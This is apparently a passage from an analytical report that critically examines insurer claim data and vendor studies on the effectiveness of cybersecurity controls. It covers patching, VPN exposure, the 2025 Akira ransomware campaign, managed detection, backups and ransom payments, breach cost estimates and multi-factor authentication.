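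*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* cites effect sizes from Coalition's 2023 report. Policyholders with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to file a claim. Those with end-of-life software, which its maker no longer patches, were 3.69 times as likely to file one, the highest ratio in the study.

The average increase of 33% in risk from a critical flaw may hide a much larger increase from a few flaws. Attackers only ever exploit about 5% of known flaws. If that share also held for critical flaws, and if each exploited flaw multiplied a firm's risk by 7.6 while the rest had no effect, the average multiplier would be 1.33 (0.05 × 7.6 + 0.95 × 1). The average would then greatly understate the danger of the exploited flaws and overstate the danger of the others, which matters when setting patch deadlines.

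The 3.69 for end-of-life software, by contrast, is probably too high to be the effect of the software alone. Coalition counted claims of every kind, and in 2023 about 56% of its claims were email account break-ins or payment frauds, few of which depend on an old server. If those claims stayed at their normal rate, all the others would have to be about seven times as frequent to give an overall ratio of 3.69 (0.56 + 0.44 × 7.1). More likely, firms with very old software also tend to have few IT staff and weak checks on payments, so the ratio at least partly reflects how badly they are run. Coalition could test this by checking whether these firms lose money to fake invoices more often than others do.

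### Email in the cloud and on a firm's own servers

Tyra's main comparison covers email claims from mid-2018 to May 2022 among At-Bay clients that had no separate email security product. Claim frequency was 0.070% for users of Google Workspace, 0.140% for users of Microsoft 365 and 0.189% for firms that ran Microsoft Exchange on their own servers. Moving to the cloud could reduce risk because Google and Microsoft patch the servers behind their cloud services, while a firm that runs its own Exchange server has to patch it or pay someone else to.

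For the two cloud services, Tyra counted only incidents that involved email, but for Exchange he also counted network attacks on the server itself. Including those attacks makes sense for a firm deciding whether to move, since moving removes the server, but the figures don't show whether Exchange lets through more malicious emails. The claim counts are also small. At-Bay had issued about 40,000 policies, and if the frequencies are per policy, the average of 0.119% comes to at most 48 claims across all three products.

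Coalition found a larger difference. Among businesses with more than $100 million in revenue, those with their own Exchange server were 260% more likely to file a claim. Because all of these firms are large, company size explains less of this difference than it might of At-Bay's. Seymour and Woods caution that firms still running their own servers usually have a reason, such as old systems that depend on them. Those systems may bring risks that moving the email would not remove.

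The gap between Google and Microsoft is even less likely to reflect security alone. Tyra suggests that attackers may prefer Microsoft 365 because more firms use it, especially larger and richer ones. The gap has also narrowed. At-Bay reports that in 2024 claim frequency was 29% below average among Google's users and 13% above average among Microsoft's, a ratio of 1.6, down from 2. Claim frequency among Google's users had tripled in a year.

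Tyra deliberately left one comparison out of the rankings. Clients that had bought an email security product filed more claims than clients that had not. He attributes this to size, since bigger firms attract more attacks and buy more products, and he is probably right. But he also writes that At-Bay had adjusted its data for size, industry and location. Either At-Bay didn't apply the adjustment to this comparison, or the adjustment didn't remove most of the effect of size. If the adjustment didn't work, size could also be distorting the published rankings.

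### Academic studies of exposed networks

University researchers have looked for the same patterns without insurers' data, measuring signs of compromise, such as infected machines, instead of claims. Nagle, Ransbotham and Westerman (2017) followed the networks of Fortune 500 companies over time and found that the number of open ports predicted several of these signs, according to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*. Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest (2019) found more botnet infections, in which criminals control machines remotely, at organisations that offered risky services. One risk they identified was peer-to-peer file sharing, which DeKoven and colleagues (2019) also studied, using traffic records from a university network.

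These results provide limited support for the insurers' findings on attack surface. Staff may clean an infected laptop before anyone steals data or interrupts the business, so a measure that prevents many infections might prevent few losses.

Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2017) studied companies that host many customers' websites on shared servers. The number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variance in abuse, such as phishing sites on its servers. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

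Security could still matter a good deal. A company with ten times as many domains will host more phishing sites than an equally careful smaller one, so most of the 71% of variance that size explained may simply reflect the number of domains. The security indicators explained about a tenth of the remaining variance (3 of 29 percentage points), and they covered only what a scanner could detect from outside. Even so, comparisons between companies can mislead if they ignore size.

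### What the Akira campaign adds

Most of the evidence so far fits two explanations. An exposed device may give attackers a way in, or it may only be a sign that a firm has few IT staff and would have had more claims whatever devices it used. A ransomware campaign in 2025 offers a way to tell these explanations apart, because the attackers changed their behaviour suddenly while the firms stayed much the same.

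At-Bay had regarded VPN devices as a risk since 2023, but had seen no strong evidence that criminals were choosing victims by the make of their device. In July 2025, Akira began to concentrate on SonicWall devices. At-Bay's index of ransomware frequency rose from 60 in the second quarter to 138 in the third, and Akira claims were 364% more frequent in the second half of the year than in the first. A SonicWall device was present in 86% of that year's Akira cases. Many attackers deployed ransomware within hours or even minutes of entry, where days or weeks are common. At-Bay takes this as a further sign that they had planned for this equipment. Akira accounted for almost 40% of the cases that Arete, an incident-response firm, handled in September, according to its *Ransomware Trends & Data Insights* (2025), and other groups were attacking SonicWall devices too.

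The 86% is another share, so it can't be interpreted without knowing how many of At-Bay's clients owned a SonicWall device, which At-Bay doesn't report. If one in five did, owners were about 25 times as likely as other clients to suffer an Akira attack, and if half did, they were still six times as likely. TechRadar's figure of 5.8 for SonicWall owners doesn't cover these attacks because its data end in March 2025, before the campaign began.

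For many of the SonicWall customers that Akira attacked, owning the device was very probably part of the cause of the claim. Poor IT staffing can't easily explain why so many victims owned one, because staffing at SonicWall's customers did not suddenly get worse in July. And if Akira had simply attacked a larger number of badly run firms, whatever device they used, owners of other makes should have made up more of the victims.

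SonicWall maintained that the campaign used a flaw it already knew about, catalogued in 2024. If that is correct, owners who had dealt with the flaw properly should have been much safer than those who had not, and how owners maintained their devices mattered as well as which product they chose. Tyra told reporters that many organisations can set up VPNs securely, but far fewer can maintain them over the years. A small firm may therefore gain more from removing such a device than from resolving to maintain it better.

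A rule that made every firm get rid of it would probably achieve less than these ratios suggest, since attackers can switch targets. Akira was exploiting Cisco devices in 2023, two years before it turned to SonicWall. Shelley Ma, who leads incident response at Coalition, told TechTarget that remote desktop had once been behind 90% to 95% of ransomware. When one firm removes a favoured target, attackers will probably move on to firms that still have it. If every firm removed it, they would have to look for another way in, and At-Bay's figures on VPNs suggest that they are good at finding one.

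## Claim files after a break-in: monitoring, backups and response plans

If attackers keep finding new ways in, losses depend largely on what they can do once inside and how quickly the victim recovers. Insurers, ransom negotiators and incident responders keep records of both, but most firms that stopped an attack early don't appear in them.

### Monitoring with and without staff

Of the At-Bay clients that Akira attacked in 2025, 60% had a leading EDR tool. The only clients that avoided full encryption also had MDR, in which staff monitor the tool around the clock. At-Bay concludes that an attack that could destroy a company becomes "a minor nuisance" when experts are monitoring.

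The 60% doesn't show that EDR failed because, like the VPN makers' shares of claims, it depends partly on how many clients used the product. If 82% of At-Bay's clients had EDR, as in Marsh McLennan's data, those clients suffered Akira attacks at a third of the rate of clients without it. If only 40% had EDR, their rate was more than twice that of the other clients.

The MDR finding has a similar gap, because At-Bay does not report how many of the firms Akira attacked had MDR. Suppose Akira attacked 100 firms and ten escaped encryption, all of them with MDR. If no other victim had MDR, it worked every time, but if 50 of the 100 had it, it failed in 40 of those 50 cases. At-Bay's statement would be true either way. At-Bay also does not report how many firms escaped. If three did, and half of all victims had MDR, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three had it even if MDR made no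 difference.

Claim files can also make managed detection and response (MDR) look less effective than it is, because an attack that MDR stops early may never become a claim. At-Bay describes a case in which an intruder used stolen VPN credentials to probe 126 machines at 2:10 a.m., and its monitoring team shut the intruder out within 15 minutes.

At-Bay sells MDR and reports that none of its MDR customers filed an Akira claim in 2025. The strength of this evidence depends on how many MDR customers At-Bay had. Help Net Security gives Coalition's ransomware frequency as 0.32% a year. If At-Bay's frequency was similar and Akira accounted for 40% of it, 1,000 customers would file an average of 1.3 Akira claims a year, and would file none about 28% of the time even if MDR did nothing. With 3,000 customers, the chance of a year without Akira claims would be only 2%. At-Bay also advertises a "99.999%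 incident avoidance rate" without giving the denominator. The denominator can hardly be customers, since one failure per 100,000 customers would require about as many customers as At-Bay has policy years in its whole data set.

Two-thirds of Akira's attacks came at night or on weekends, so a security team that kept office hours would have missed most of them. That is a good reason to expect round-the-clock staffing to help. It doesn't mean Akira chose quiet hours, because 76% of the hours in a week fall outside a 40-hour working week.

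To measure how much MDR helps, At-Bay would have to count its clients with MDR, with EDR alone and with neither, then report how many firms in each group Akira broke into, how many it encrypted and what the claims cost. The comparison would be fairest among owners of SonicWall devices, since Akira was looking for those devices. At-Bay says it holds data on its clients' technology from before each incident, so it could probably publish these figures.

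### Backups and the decision to pay

For a backup to reduce ransomware losses, it has to survive the attack and restore systems fast enough for the victim to refuse the ransom, and refusing has to cost less than paying. In 2025, 86% of Coalition policyholders hit by ransomware refused to pay, and Coalition (2026) takes this as a sign that they had viable backups and response plans. At At-Bay, 68% of clients that received a demand did not pay. Neither insurer compares refusal rates for victims with and without working backups.

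Of Coalition's ransomware claimants, 14% paid a ransom, averaging $355,000, which comes to about $50,000 of the $262,000 average claim. Of At-Bay's, 32% paid an average of $370,000, or about $118,000 of the $508,000 average claim. If none had paid and nothing else had changed, the average claim would have fallen by only about a fifth, so most of the financial benefit of backups would have to come from shorter shutdowns.

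The share of ransomware victims who pay varies widely with the source of the data. In *Mitigating Ransomware Risk*, Copic, Krone and colleagues (2022) studied 422 attacks from the files of Kivu, a ransom negotiation and recovery firm, and found that 72% of victims paid. They point out that a company that can restore quickly from backups doesn't need to hire a negotiator. Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analyzed 1,288 cases that Arete investigated and put the share at 80% in *Mitigating Ransomware's Impact, Vol. 1*. In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues combined Dutch police reports with an incident response company's files and found very different rates in the two.

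| Source | Victims counted | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Policyholders hit by ransomware, 2025 | 14% |
| Meurs and colleagues | Dutch victims known only to the police | 21% |
| At-Bay | Clients that received a demand, 2025 | 32% |
| Sophos | Survey respondents with encrypted data, 2026 | 48% |
| Meurs and colleagues | Victims known only to the response company | 52% |
| Copic and colleagues | Kivu's cases, 2019 to 2022 | 72% |
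| Cyentia Institute | Arete's cases | 80% |

Comparisons within one set of files avoid some of this problem. In Arete's cases, victims that had shown they could recover were 19.7% less likely to pay than those that only "had backups". The Cyentia Institute also found that victims with MFA on even some accounts were 12.5% less likely to pay. MFA may protect a few backups, but it can't restore files, so part of that 12.5% is probably because organizations that use MFA are better run. The same could be true of part of the 19.7%. Cyentia's *Reining in Ransomware, Vol. 2* reports that victims were 20% less likely to pay if the attackers had failed to gain higher privileges, which suggests that limiting administrator rights can reduce the damage after a break-in.

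The Dutch data separate having a backup from being able to use it:

| State of backups | Victims | Share that paid | Average ransom among payers | Average across all victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 27% | €51,000 | €14,000 |
| Present, nothing recoverable | 78 | 58% | €361,000 | €208,000 |
| Partly recoverable | 87 | 28% | €488,000 | €135,000 |
| Fully recoverable | 122 | 11% | €1,513,000 | €161,000 |

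Of the victims with some kind of backup, 29% paid the ransom, compared with 27% of those with none. A questionnaire with only a yes-or-no question about backups would therefore have shown no benefit from them.

Meurs and colleagues suggest that firms with valuable data are more likely to keep backups. Such firms would also have more reason to pay when their backups fail. If so, comparing only firms that had backups is more informative. Among these, 58% of firms that could recover nothing paid, compared with 11% of those that could recover everything, a rate about 80% lower. This comparison still isn't entirely fair, because a firm that protects its backups well probably protects other things well too.

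University of Twente's *UT maps decision making processes of victims of ransomware* gave the study's better-known figure, that organisations with recoverable backups were up to 27.4 times less likely to pay. That figure is an odds ratio adjusted for other factors. The payment rates of 27% and 11% differ by a factor of 2.5, and even the unadjusted odds ratio is only 3.1.

After adjusting for revenue and other factors, the researchers found no clear link between recoverable backups and the size of the ransoms paid. The last column of the table shows much higher ransom losses for victims with perfect backups than for victims with none, but thirteen payers, who paid €19.7 million between them, account for the difference. Ransoms vary so widely that a few large ones dominate any average. Among all the Dutch victims that paid, the mean was €431,000 and the median €35,000.

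In Sophos' *The Impact Of Compromised Backups On Ransomware Outcomes* (2024), a survey of 2,974 organisations hit by ransomware, 94% said the attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and 57% of the attempts succeeded. A survey by the backup vendor Veeam put attempts at 96%, according to Campus Technology's *Only Half of Ransomware-Compromised Data Will Be Recovered* (2024). In Sophos' survey, 67% of victims with compromised backups paid the ransom, compared with 36% of other victims. Their median recovery cost was $3 million, compared with $375,000 for the others.

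Compromised backups probably don't explain all of the eightfold difference in cost. Attackers encrypted the live data of 85% of the firms with compromised backups, compared with 52% of the others. Losing a backup doesn't make the original files easier to encrypt, so the first group probably had weaker defences in general, as Sophos acknowledges.

Victims sometimes restore from backups and pay the ransom as well. In Sophos's 2026 survey, 66% of victims with encrypted data used backups and 48% paid, so at least 14% did both. The average recovery cost rose 11% to $1.7 million, although the median payment fell.

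Paying doesn't guarantee a quick recovery. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025), in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, followed the 119 payers in the Dutch data. Three never received a decryption key, eight received one that was faulty or incomplete at first, and at least nine faced a further demand. One service company paid about €300,000 after two hours of negotiation and was still down for nine days. But refusing can be expensive too. Another company, which had no backups, paid about €10,000 and then received a demand for a further €1.3 million. It refused, and recovery cost €2.5 million to €3.5 million. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of small losses unless the victims could restore their systems.

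### When attackers steal the data

Backups can't make stolen customer records or model weights secret again. In 2025, attackers both stole and encrypted data in 70% of Coalition's ransomware claims, and stole data without encrypting it in another 15%. The average loss was $299,000 when attackers did both, $205,000 for theft alone and $138,000 for encryption alone, Help Net Security reports.

If better backups let every victim restore its systems instantly and for free, the encryption-only claims would cost nothing, and the combined attacks would cost about as much as theft alone. On this rough estimate, the average ransomware claim would fall by a third, from about $261,000 to $174,000. The estimate assumes that the victims of theft alone are otherwise similar to the rest, and it leaves out what existing backups already save.

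Theft probably isn't the whole reason the combined attacks cost more. An intruder with enough time to copy data also has time to do other damage, and larger firms have more data worth stealing. In the Dutch study, the average ransom among payers was about 14 times as high when the attacker had stolen data. When Meurs and colleagues adjusted for revenue, insurance and other factors, the ratio fell to 4.4. Theft had no clear effect on whether victims paid.

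Extortion over stolen data has become more common. Cyentia Institute found data theft in 9% of Arete's investigations in 2019 and 53% in 2022. Claims Journal's *Cyber Claims Data Shows ‘New Economics’ of Cybercrime* (2026) reports that demands to suppress stolen data rose from 49% of extortion claims at the insurer Resilience in the first half of 2025 to 65% in the second half. The article describes the shift as a way around stronger backups. If that is right, a rule requiring backups everywhere would save less than today's comparisons between firms suggest, because more attackers would turn to theft.

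Shelley Ma of Coalition advises firms to reduce the amount of sensitive data they keep, separate the most valuable data from the rest of the network and encrypt what they keep. The advice makes sense, but Coalition's published claim averages don't compare firms that follow it with firms that don't.

### Response plans and IBM's cost estimates

In the Kivu study, the responders on each case named three controls, from a standard list of 20, that would have prevented or limited the attack. They named malware defences in 51% of cases, control of administrator privileges in 46% and log monitoring in 43%. They hardly ever named organisational measures, which include incident response planning. Yet incident response had the largest potential savings, at $333,000, ahead of vulnerability management at $238,000 and log monitoring at $197,000.

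Both results could be true if the responders named response planning in only a few cases, some with very large ransoms. The $333,000 figure would then depend on a handful of payments. It also covers only ransoms, and it is based on incident response vendors' opinions of what would have happened with better planning.

The evidence that a fast response helps is better for payment fraud, where banks can freeze stolen money only until the thieves move it. Of the At-Bay clients that reported a fraud within three days, 70% recovered at least some of the money, compared with 53% of those that took four to 14 days and 28% of those that took 15 to 30. Some late reports may concern frauds that were harder to trace, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A plan that tells staff whom to call would cost very little.

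IBM publishes the best-known estimates of how much money controls save. Its 2026 study covers 602 breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, which cost $4.99 million on average, according to *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson. Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average, and shorter ones $4.32 million. Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, reports that breaches cost $1.93 million less and were 65 days shorter at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security than at those that did not use them. His list of practices that helped also includes encryption, identity management and security testing, but does not include response planning.

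Speed alone can't easily explain the $1.93 million, since the gap between long and short breaches is only $1.33 million. Automation may save money in other ways, or the organisations that use it extensively may differ from the rest. The gap between long and short breaches may also partly reflect their complexity, because complicated breaches tend to take longer and cost more however good the response is. Underhill also reports that internal teams contained breaches about 15% faster than external providers. That doesn't support MDR, although organisations with capable internal teams may already have been better prepared.

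The costs are partly guesswork. Detection work and lost business made up nearly two-thirds of the total, and lost business has to be estimated because no invoice records it. IBM's research partner, the Ponemon Institute, has traditionally asked staff at breached organisations to estimate such costs in interviews. Staff who believe their new tools worked well may give lower estimates, whatever the organisation lost. IBM's average is 23 times At-Bay's average claim and 43 times Coalition's, so the dollar savings IBM reports can't apply to the small businesses that make up most of those insurers' clients.

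### Why two insurers' averages moved in opposite directions

Coalition's average claim fell 19% in 2025, to $116,000, while At-Bay's rose 2% to a record $221,000. The two insurers' results diverged more for ransomware, where the average claim fell 19% at Coalition and rose 16% at At-Bay.

Client size can't fully explain this. Among firms with revenue below $25 million, Coalition's average fell 15% to $77,000, according to Risk & Insurance, while At-Bay's rose 26% to $180,000. Among the largest firms, both averages fell. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports that Chubb's costs were stable for small firms but rose sharply for large ones.

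Coalition's average claim fell partly because the mix of claims changed. It had more claims for email account break-ins, which averaged $27,000, and fewer for payment fraud, which averaged $141,000. The published changes imply that this shift accounts for roughly a third of the drop. The rest came from cheaper claims within each category.

At-Bay's figures don't support its attribution of the rise in small firms' ransomware costs to Akira. Among firms with revenue below $25 million, Akira claims averaged about $419,000 and all ransomware claims averaged $422,000, so attacks by other groups must have cost about as much as Akira's.

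Different accounting methods may also help explain why Coalition's average claim fell while At-Bay's rose. At-Bay estimates the final cost of each year's claims, including lawsuits not yet filed. About 6% of its ransomware claims from 2023 and 2024 led to class actions, often months after the attack. If Coalition counts only the costs known so far, its 2025 average will rise as cases develop. Both insurers can be right about their own clients. Coalition credits the fall to businesses getting better at limiting damage, and At-Bay partly blames the rise on small firms' underinvestment in security, but a change in the average claim is poor evidence for either explanation.

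### Missing costs in the claim averages

At-Bay's figures for business interruption don't match its overall average for ransomware. Claims with an interruption payment averaged $510,000, those without one averaged $168,000, and one claim in three had one. Together they give

1/3 × $510,000 + 2/3 × $168,000 = $282,000

which is far below the $508,000 that At-Bay reports for all ransomware claims. To reach that figure, 99% of the claims would have needed an interruption payment. One possible explanation is that the overall average includes projected future costs and the other two don't, but At-Bay doesn't say so. It uses the gap to suggest that early detection could save several hundred thousand dollars per incident. Even with consistent figures, the gap would overstate the saving, because the attacks that shut a business down tend to be worse in other ways as well.

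Claim records omit the part of a loss above the policy limit, which can hide a control's effect. At-Bay's biggest interruption claim, for example, was capped at $5 million. Suppose ten firms have no working backups, and nine lose $200,000 each while the tenth loses $15 million. Their true average loss is $1.68 million, but an insurer with a $5 million limit records an average of $680,000. If all ten had backups that cut the largest loss to $5 million and left the other nine unchanged, the true average would fall by 60%, to $680,000, but the insurer's recorded average would stay the same.

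Policy limits therefore hide the value of controls that prevent catastrophes more than the value of other controls. Analysts can partly correct for this by treating a claim that reaches the $5 million limit as a loss of at least that amount, much as medical researchers treat a patient still alive at the end of a trial as having survived at least that long. At-Bay doesn't mention such a correction in its description of its method.

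## Login records and multi-factor authentication

Insurers' claim files don't include the logins that MFA blocked, but Microsoft and Google record them. Their data show that MFA stops almost every attempt to take over an account. The reduction in incidents is much smaller. Marsh McLennan's signal strength of 1.44 for firms that use MFA throughout the company corresponds to 31% fewer incidents.

### Microsoft's estimate for commercial accounts

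Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?*, studied commercial accounts, the kind that employers and universities give their staff. They began with accounts on Microsoft's login service that showed suspicious activity between 22 April and 22 September 2022. Specialists examined the logs of a sample and confirmed 1,525 compromises among accounts with MFA and 15,195 in a comparison group without it.

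Most compromises never reach such a review. Microsoft can't check billions of accounts by hand, and many victims simply change their password and tell nobody. To estimate the total, the researchers used the benchmark-multiplier method, which epidemiologists use to count drug users. If clinics treated 200 drug users in a city, and a survey suggests that a tenth of the city's drug users went to a clinic, the city has about 2,000. For accounts, the equivalent is

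estimated compromises = confirmed compromises / share of all compromises that reviewers confirmed

The researchers estimated that share from random samples of accounts. Their results imply about 2.6% for accounts with MFA and 0.21% for accounts without it. The estimated totals were 59,414 compromises with MFA, or 0.0079% of those accounts, and 7,085,925 without it, or 1.0071%. The reduction in risk is therefore

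1 − 0.0079/1.0071 ≈ 0.992, or 99.2%

Sampling error makes little difference. The least and most favourable ends of the published intervals give reductions of about 98.9% and 99.4%.

The estimated shares of compromises that reviewers confirmed, with and without MFA, matter more. The published rates imply roughly 750 million accounts with MFA and 700 million without, so the confirmed compromises alone would give a reduction of about 91%. The figure rises to 99.2% because Meyer and colleagues estimated that reviewers had confirmed one in 39 compromises with MFA but only one in 466 without it. That difference may be correct, for instance if Microsoft reviewed accounts with MFA more often, but they don't explain it. They also don't explain how they identified the compromised accounts in their random samples, a step the method requires.

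The study also did not adjust for other differences between the accounts. An organisation that requires MFA may also insist on better passwords, for example. But such differences would have to be very large to explain the whole result. If MFA actually prevented 90% of compromises, the accounts with MFA would have to be about 13 times safer to begin with for it to appear to prevent 99.2%.

Microsoft reported in an older statistic that 99.9% of compromised accounts had no MFA. That share depends partly on how many accounts use MFA. It fell to 99.17% by 2022, but MFA adoption had grown at least fivefold since 2019. If a tenth of accounts had MFA in 2019 and half in 2022, both figures imply that MFA reduces the risk of compromise by about 99%.

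### Leaked passwords and text-message codes

Meyer and colleagues also examined 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked. In the 30 days before Microsoft discovered the leaks, attackers had tried the correct password on 7,861 accounts that had MFA, and MFA stopped them in 98.56% of cases. This part of the study has no comparison group without MFA, so calling the result a 98.56% reduction in risk assumes that the attackers would otherwise have entered every account. That is probably close to the truth, because they had the correct passwords. For the same reason, stronger passwords can't explain why these attackers failed, which rules out one form of confounding.

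Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases. Microsoft's Authenticator app failed in 0.97% when it asked the user to approve a notification and in 0.99% when it generated a code. Meyer and colleagues describe text messages as 40.8% less effective, but that is the relative difference in failure rates, and both methods stopped more than 98% of attacks. The estimate is based on only about 113 failures. If about two-thirds of the accounts used text messages, as the rates imply, its 95% interval runs from roughly 8% to 62%.

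### Google's study of login challenges

Google asks for extra proof of identity when a login looks suspicious, even if the user has never turned on MFA. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, matched more than 350,000 hijacking attempts from early 2018 with the outcomes of these challenges. They counted a challenge as successful whenever the hijacker failed to pass it, including when the hijacker gave up. The margins below are for 95% confidence intervals:

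| Challenge | Phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt on the user's device | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
| Code by text message | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
| Code from an app | 94% ± 7 | too few cases |
| Hardware security key | 100% ± 28 | both of two cases |
| Naming the last login location | 10% ± 2 | too few cases |

Doerfler and colleagues also give 94% and 76% as summary figures for all device-based challenges. Those are the lowest results in that group, from app codes and text messages respectively, and prompts did better on both measures. A prompt shows where the login is coming from and the type of device, so a victim may notice that someone else is logging in.

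The targeted attacks involved only 214 accounts. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019), Google's summary of the study, describes hackers for hire who charge about $750 per account and may keep trying for a month. The share of individual attempts blocked overstates the protection against attackers who keep trying. If each attempt were independent, a method that stops 76% of attempts would stop three in a row only 44% of the time.

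All six people who wrote the Microsoft study worked for Microsoft, and five of the seven who wrote the other worked for Google, so both companies were measuring their own products. Outsiders can't check the logs or the reviewers' judgements. This is most worrying for Microsoft's two review shares, because choosing different shares can move the estimate from 91% to 99.2%. But commercial interest doesn't easily explain why attackers with correct passwords so rarely got in, or why two competitors found much the same thing. Google also published unflattering results. Text-message challenges let through 24% of targeted attempts, and 52% of legitimate users failed to sign in at first when challenged.

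### Session theft

Doerfler and colleagues suspected that some phishers were relaying codes to Google in real time. Criminals now rent out this technique, called adversary-in-the-middle phishing, as a service. The victim visits a fake page whose server relays traffic between the victim and the real login page. After the victim enters a password and completes the MFA check, the real site issues a session cookie, a string of data that keeps a browser logged in. The attacker copies the cookie and can use the account without another check.

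A code from a text message or an app can't protect against a fake login page, because the code doesn't depend on the address of the page where the user types it. A hardware key produces its proof for the address the browser is visiting, so a fake page can't reuse it. Passkeys work the same way but can be stored on a phone or computer.

Phishing-resistant MFA protects an account only if the attacker can't switch to a weaker method. IntelFusions' *Phishing service switches off security keys to beat MFA* (2026) describes BigBear 2.0, a service whose fake Microsoft 365 pages disable security keys so that the victim falls back on a method the attacker can defeat. Researchers at the security firm CloudSEK accessed its control panel and found 4,148 session cookies and 474 complete logins that had bypassed MFA. *BigBear 2.0 Bypasses Microsoft 365 MFA at 258 Firms* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the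 service bypassed MFA at 258 organisations. A firm that buys hardware keys but leaves text messages as a backup would remain exposed. Google's 2018 system offered some protection against this because a user who failed one challenge couldn't then choose a weaker class of challenge.

The Hacker News' *Mirage2FA Surge Hits 4,500 US and EU Companies* (2026) reports more than 9,000 potential session thefts by a similar kit. Neither total can be used to calculate MFA's failure rate, because nobody has published how many attempts failed. The 474 logins are fewer than 1% of the 59,414 compromises that Microsoft estimated among accounts with MFA in five months of 2022, so these cases don't contradict the 99.2% figure.

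Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) says that modern MFA still reduces the risk of compromise by more than 99%, but it shows no calculation beside the claim. Of the identity attacks Microsoft detected between April and June 2025, more than 97% were password guessing and 0.24% were adversary-in-the-middle attacks, which steal login sessions. These are shares of attempts, and most guesses fail. If one guess in 10,000 succeeded, compared with one adversary-in-the-middle attack in ten, a million attacks would include about 97 successful guesses and about 240 successful adversary-in-the-middle attacks. The rarer method would then account for most of the successful attacks of these two kinds.

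Malware that steals cookies from the victim's own computer made up another 2.4% of attacks, ten times the share of adversary-in-the-middle phishing. Phishing-resistant MFA doesn't help against this malware, because the theft happens after a genuine login. Stolen cookies could also distort studies like Microsoft's, because reviewers who mistake a thief's session for the owner's will miss compromises among accounts with MFA and overestimate MFA's effect.

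### From one account to 500

An intruder usually needs only one account to get into an organisation. If each account carries the risk that Meyer and colleagues estimated, and if compromises are independent, the chance that an organisation with 500 accounts has at least one compromise in five months is

- with no MFA: 1 − (1 − 0.010071)^500 ≈ 99%
- with MFA on every account: 1 − (1 − 0.000079)^500 ≈ 4%
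- with ten accounts exempt: 1 − (1 − 0.000079)^490 × (1 − 0.010071)^10 ≈ 13%

MFA cuts each account's risk by 99.2%, but it cuts the organisation's risk by about 96% if every account is covered and by about 87% if ten are exempt. Those ten accounts are 2% of the total and contribute 72% of the expected compromises.

The 13% is too low, because attackers look for accounts without MFA. Cisco Talos' *Phishing and MFA exploitation targeting the keys to the kingdom*, an analysis of attacks in 2025, finds that compromising devices, one way around MFA, works best where MFA use is patchy. If attackers' attention made each exempt account ten times as risky, the organisation's chance of a compromise would be about 67%, only a third lower than with no MFA. The intruder at Advanced, the NHS supplier, found an account without MFA.

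Organisations often have practical reasons for exemptions. Thomas and Moscicki report that 38% of users in one experiment didn't have their phone with them when Google asked them to verify their identity. Scripts and other software also log in through accounts, and they can't approve a prompt on a phone. Microsoft's 2025 report warns that attackers are turning to these software accounts, which often have extensive permissions and weak controls.

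The 99% figure for an organisation with no MFA is probably too high for a typical business, because compromises are concentrated in some organisations. Universities and research institutes accounted for 39% of the identity compromises Microsoft observed in the first half of 2025. A compromised account also rarely leads to an insurance claim. Only 1.54% of Coalition's clients filed a claim of any kind in 2025, so a control could prevent nearly all account compromises and still fail to prevent many of the few that become expensive.

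### Why claims show a smaller effect

Insurance claims support partial roll-out more directly than any other explanation. Risk & Insurance's *MFA Misconfiguration Is the Costliest Point of Failure in Manufacturing Cyber Claims* (2026) reported that misconfigured MFA accounted for about 26% of manufacturers' losses, compared with 8% for having no MFA. The figures come from the insurer Resilience, which analysed its own manufacturing claims from March 2021 to February 2026. Resilience's *What nearly five years of claims data reveals about manufacturing cyber risk* counts MFA as misconfigured if a firm set it up improperly, didn't enforce it on all accounts or left ways around it.

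One attack may have produced most of that 26%. In its press release, Resilience (2026) attributes the figure to misconfigured MFA in general in one place, and in another to its most expensive loss, an attack by the BlackCat ransomware group. If that attack accounted for 20 of the 26 percentage points, then without it misconfigured MFA would account for 7.5% of the remaining losses and missing MFA for 10%, reversing their order.

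Resilience doesn't report how many of its clients had badly configured MFA or how many had none, so even the full figures don't show that bad configuration is worse than having no MFA. If 5% of clients had no MFA and 95% had some, losses from missing MFA per firm without it would be about six times losses from misconfigured MFA per firm with it. The claims do show that a firm can truthfully report having MFA and still lose a great deal of money through a gap in it, and a questionnaire like Marsh McLennan's would record such a firm as protected.

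MFA also can't stop intruders who exploit a software flaw. Resilience attributes about 13% of manufacturers' losses to such flaws. In the AI-orchestrated intrusions Microsoft (2026) has observed, the attackers consistently got in through internet-facing services with known flaws. Stolen credentials remain important, however. Access brokers, criminals who break into networks and sell the access, used credentials in 80% of cases and software flaws in 17%, according to figures from the intelligence firm Intel 471 cited in Microsoft's 2025 report. These brokers may work differently from criminals who carry out their own attacks.

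Gaps in MFA coverage, combined with incidents that don't begin with a stolen login, could explain Marsh McLennan's result. In the example with ten exempt accounts at ten times the normal risk, MFA reduces expected compromises from 5.0 to 1.05, or by 79%. Assuming that 40% of incidents begin with a stolen login and that incidents fall in proportion to compromises, this roll-out would prevent about 32% of all incidents (0.40 × 0.79), close to the 31% in the questionnaire study. The calculation shows that MFA can be very effective for each account it protects and still have a modest effect on claims.

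Better attackers probably explain less of the gap, at least in the older data. Session theft has become easier to buy, and in Google's data, determined attackers get past text-message codes far more often than ordinary phishers do. But if session theft were the main cause of the weak result, firms with phishing-resistant MFA should have far fewer breaches than firms with other kinds. Marsh McLennan's 2025 comparison found a difference of only 9%, though some firms with phishing-resistant MFA may have kept weaker methods as a backup, which would shrink the difference.

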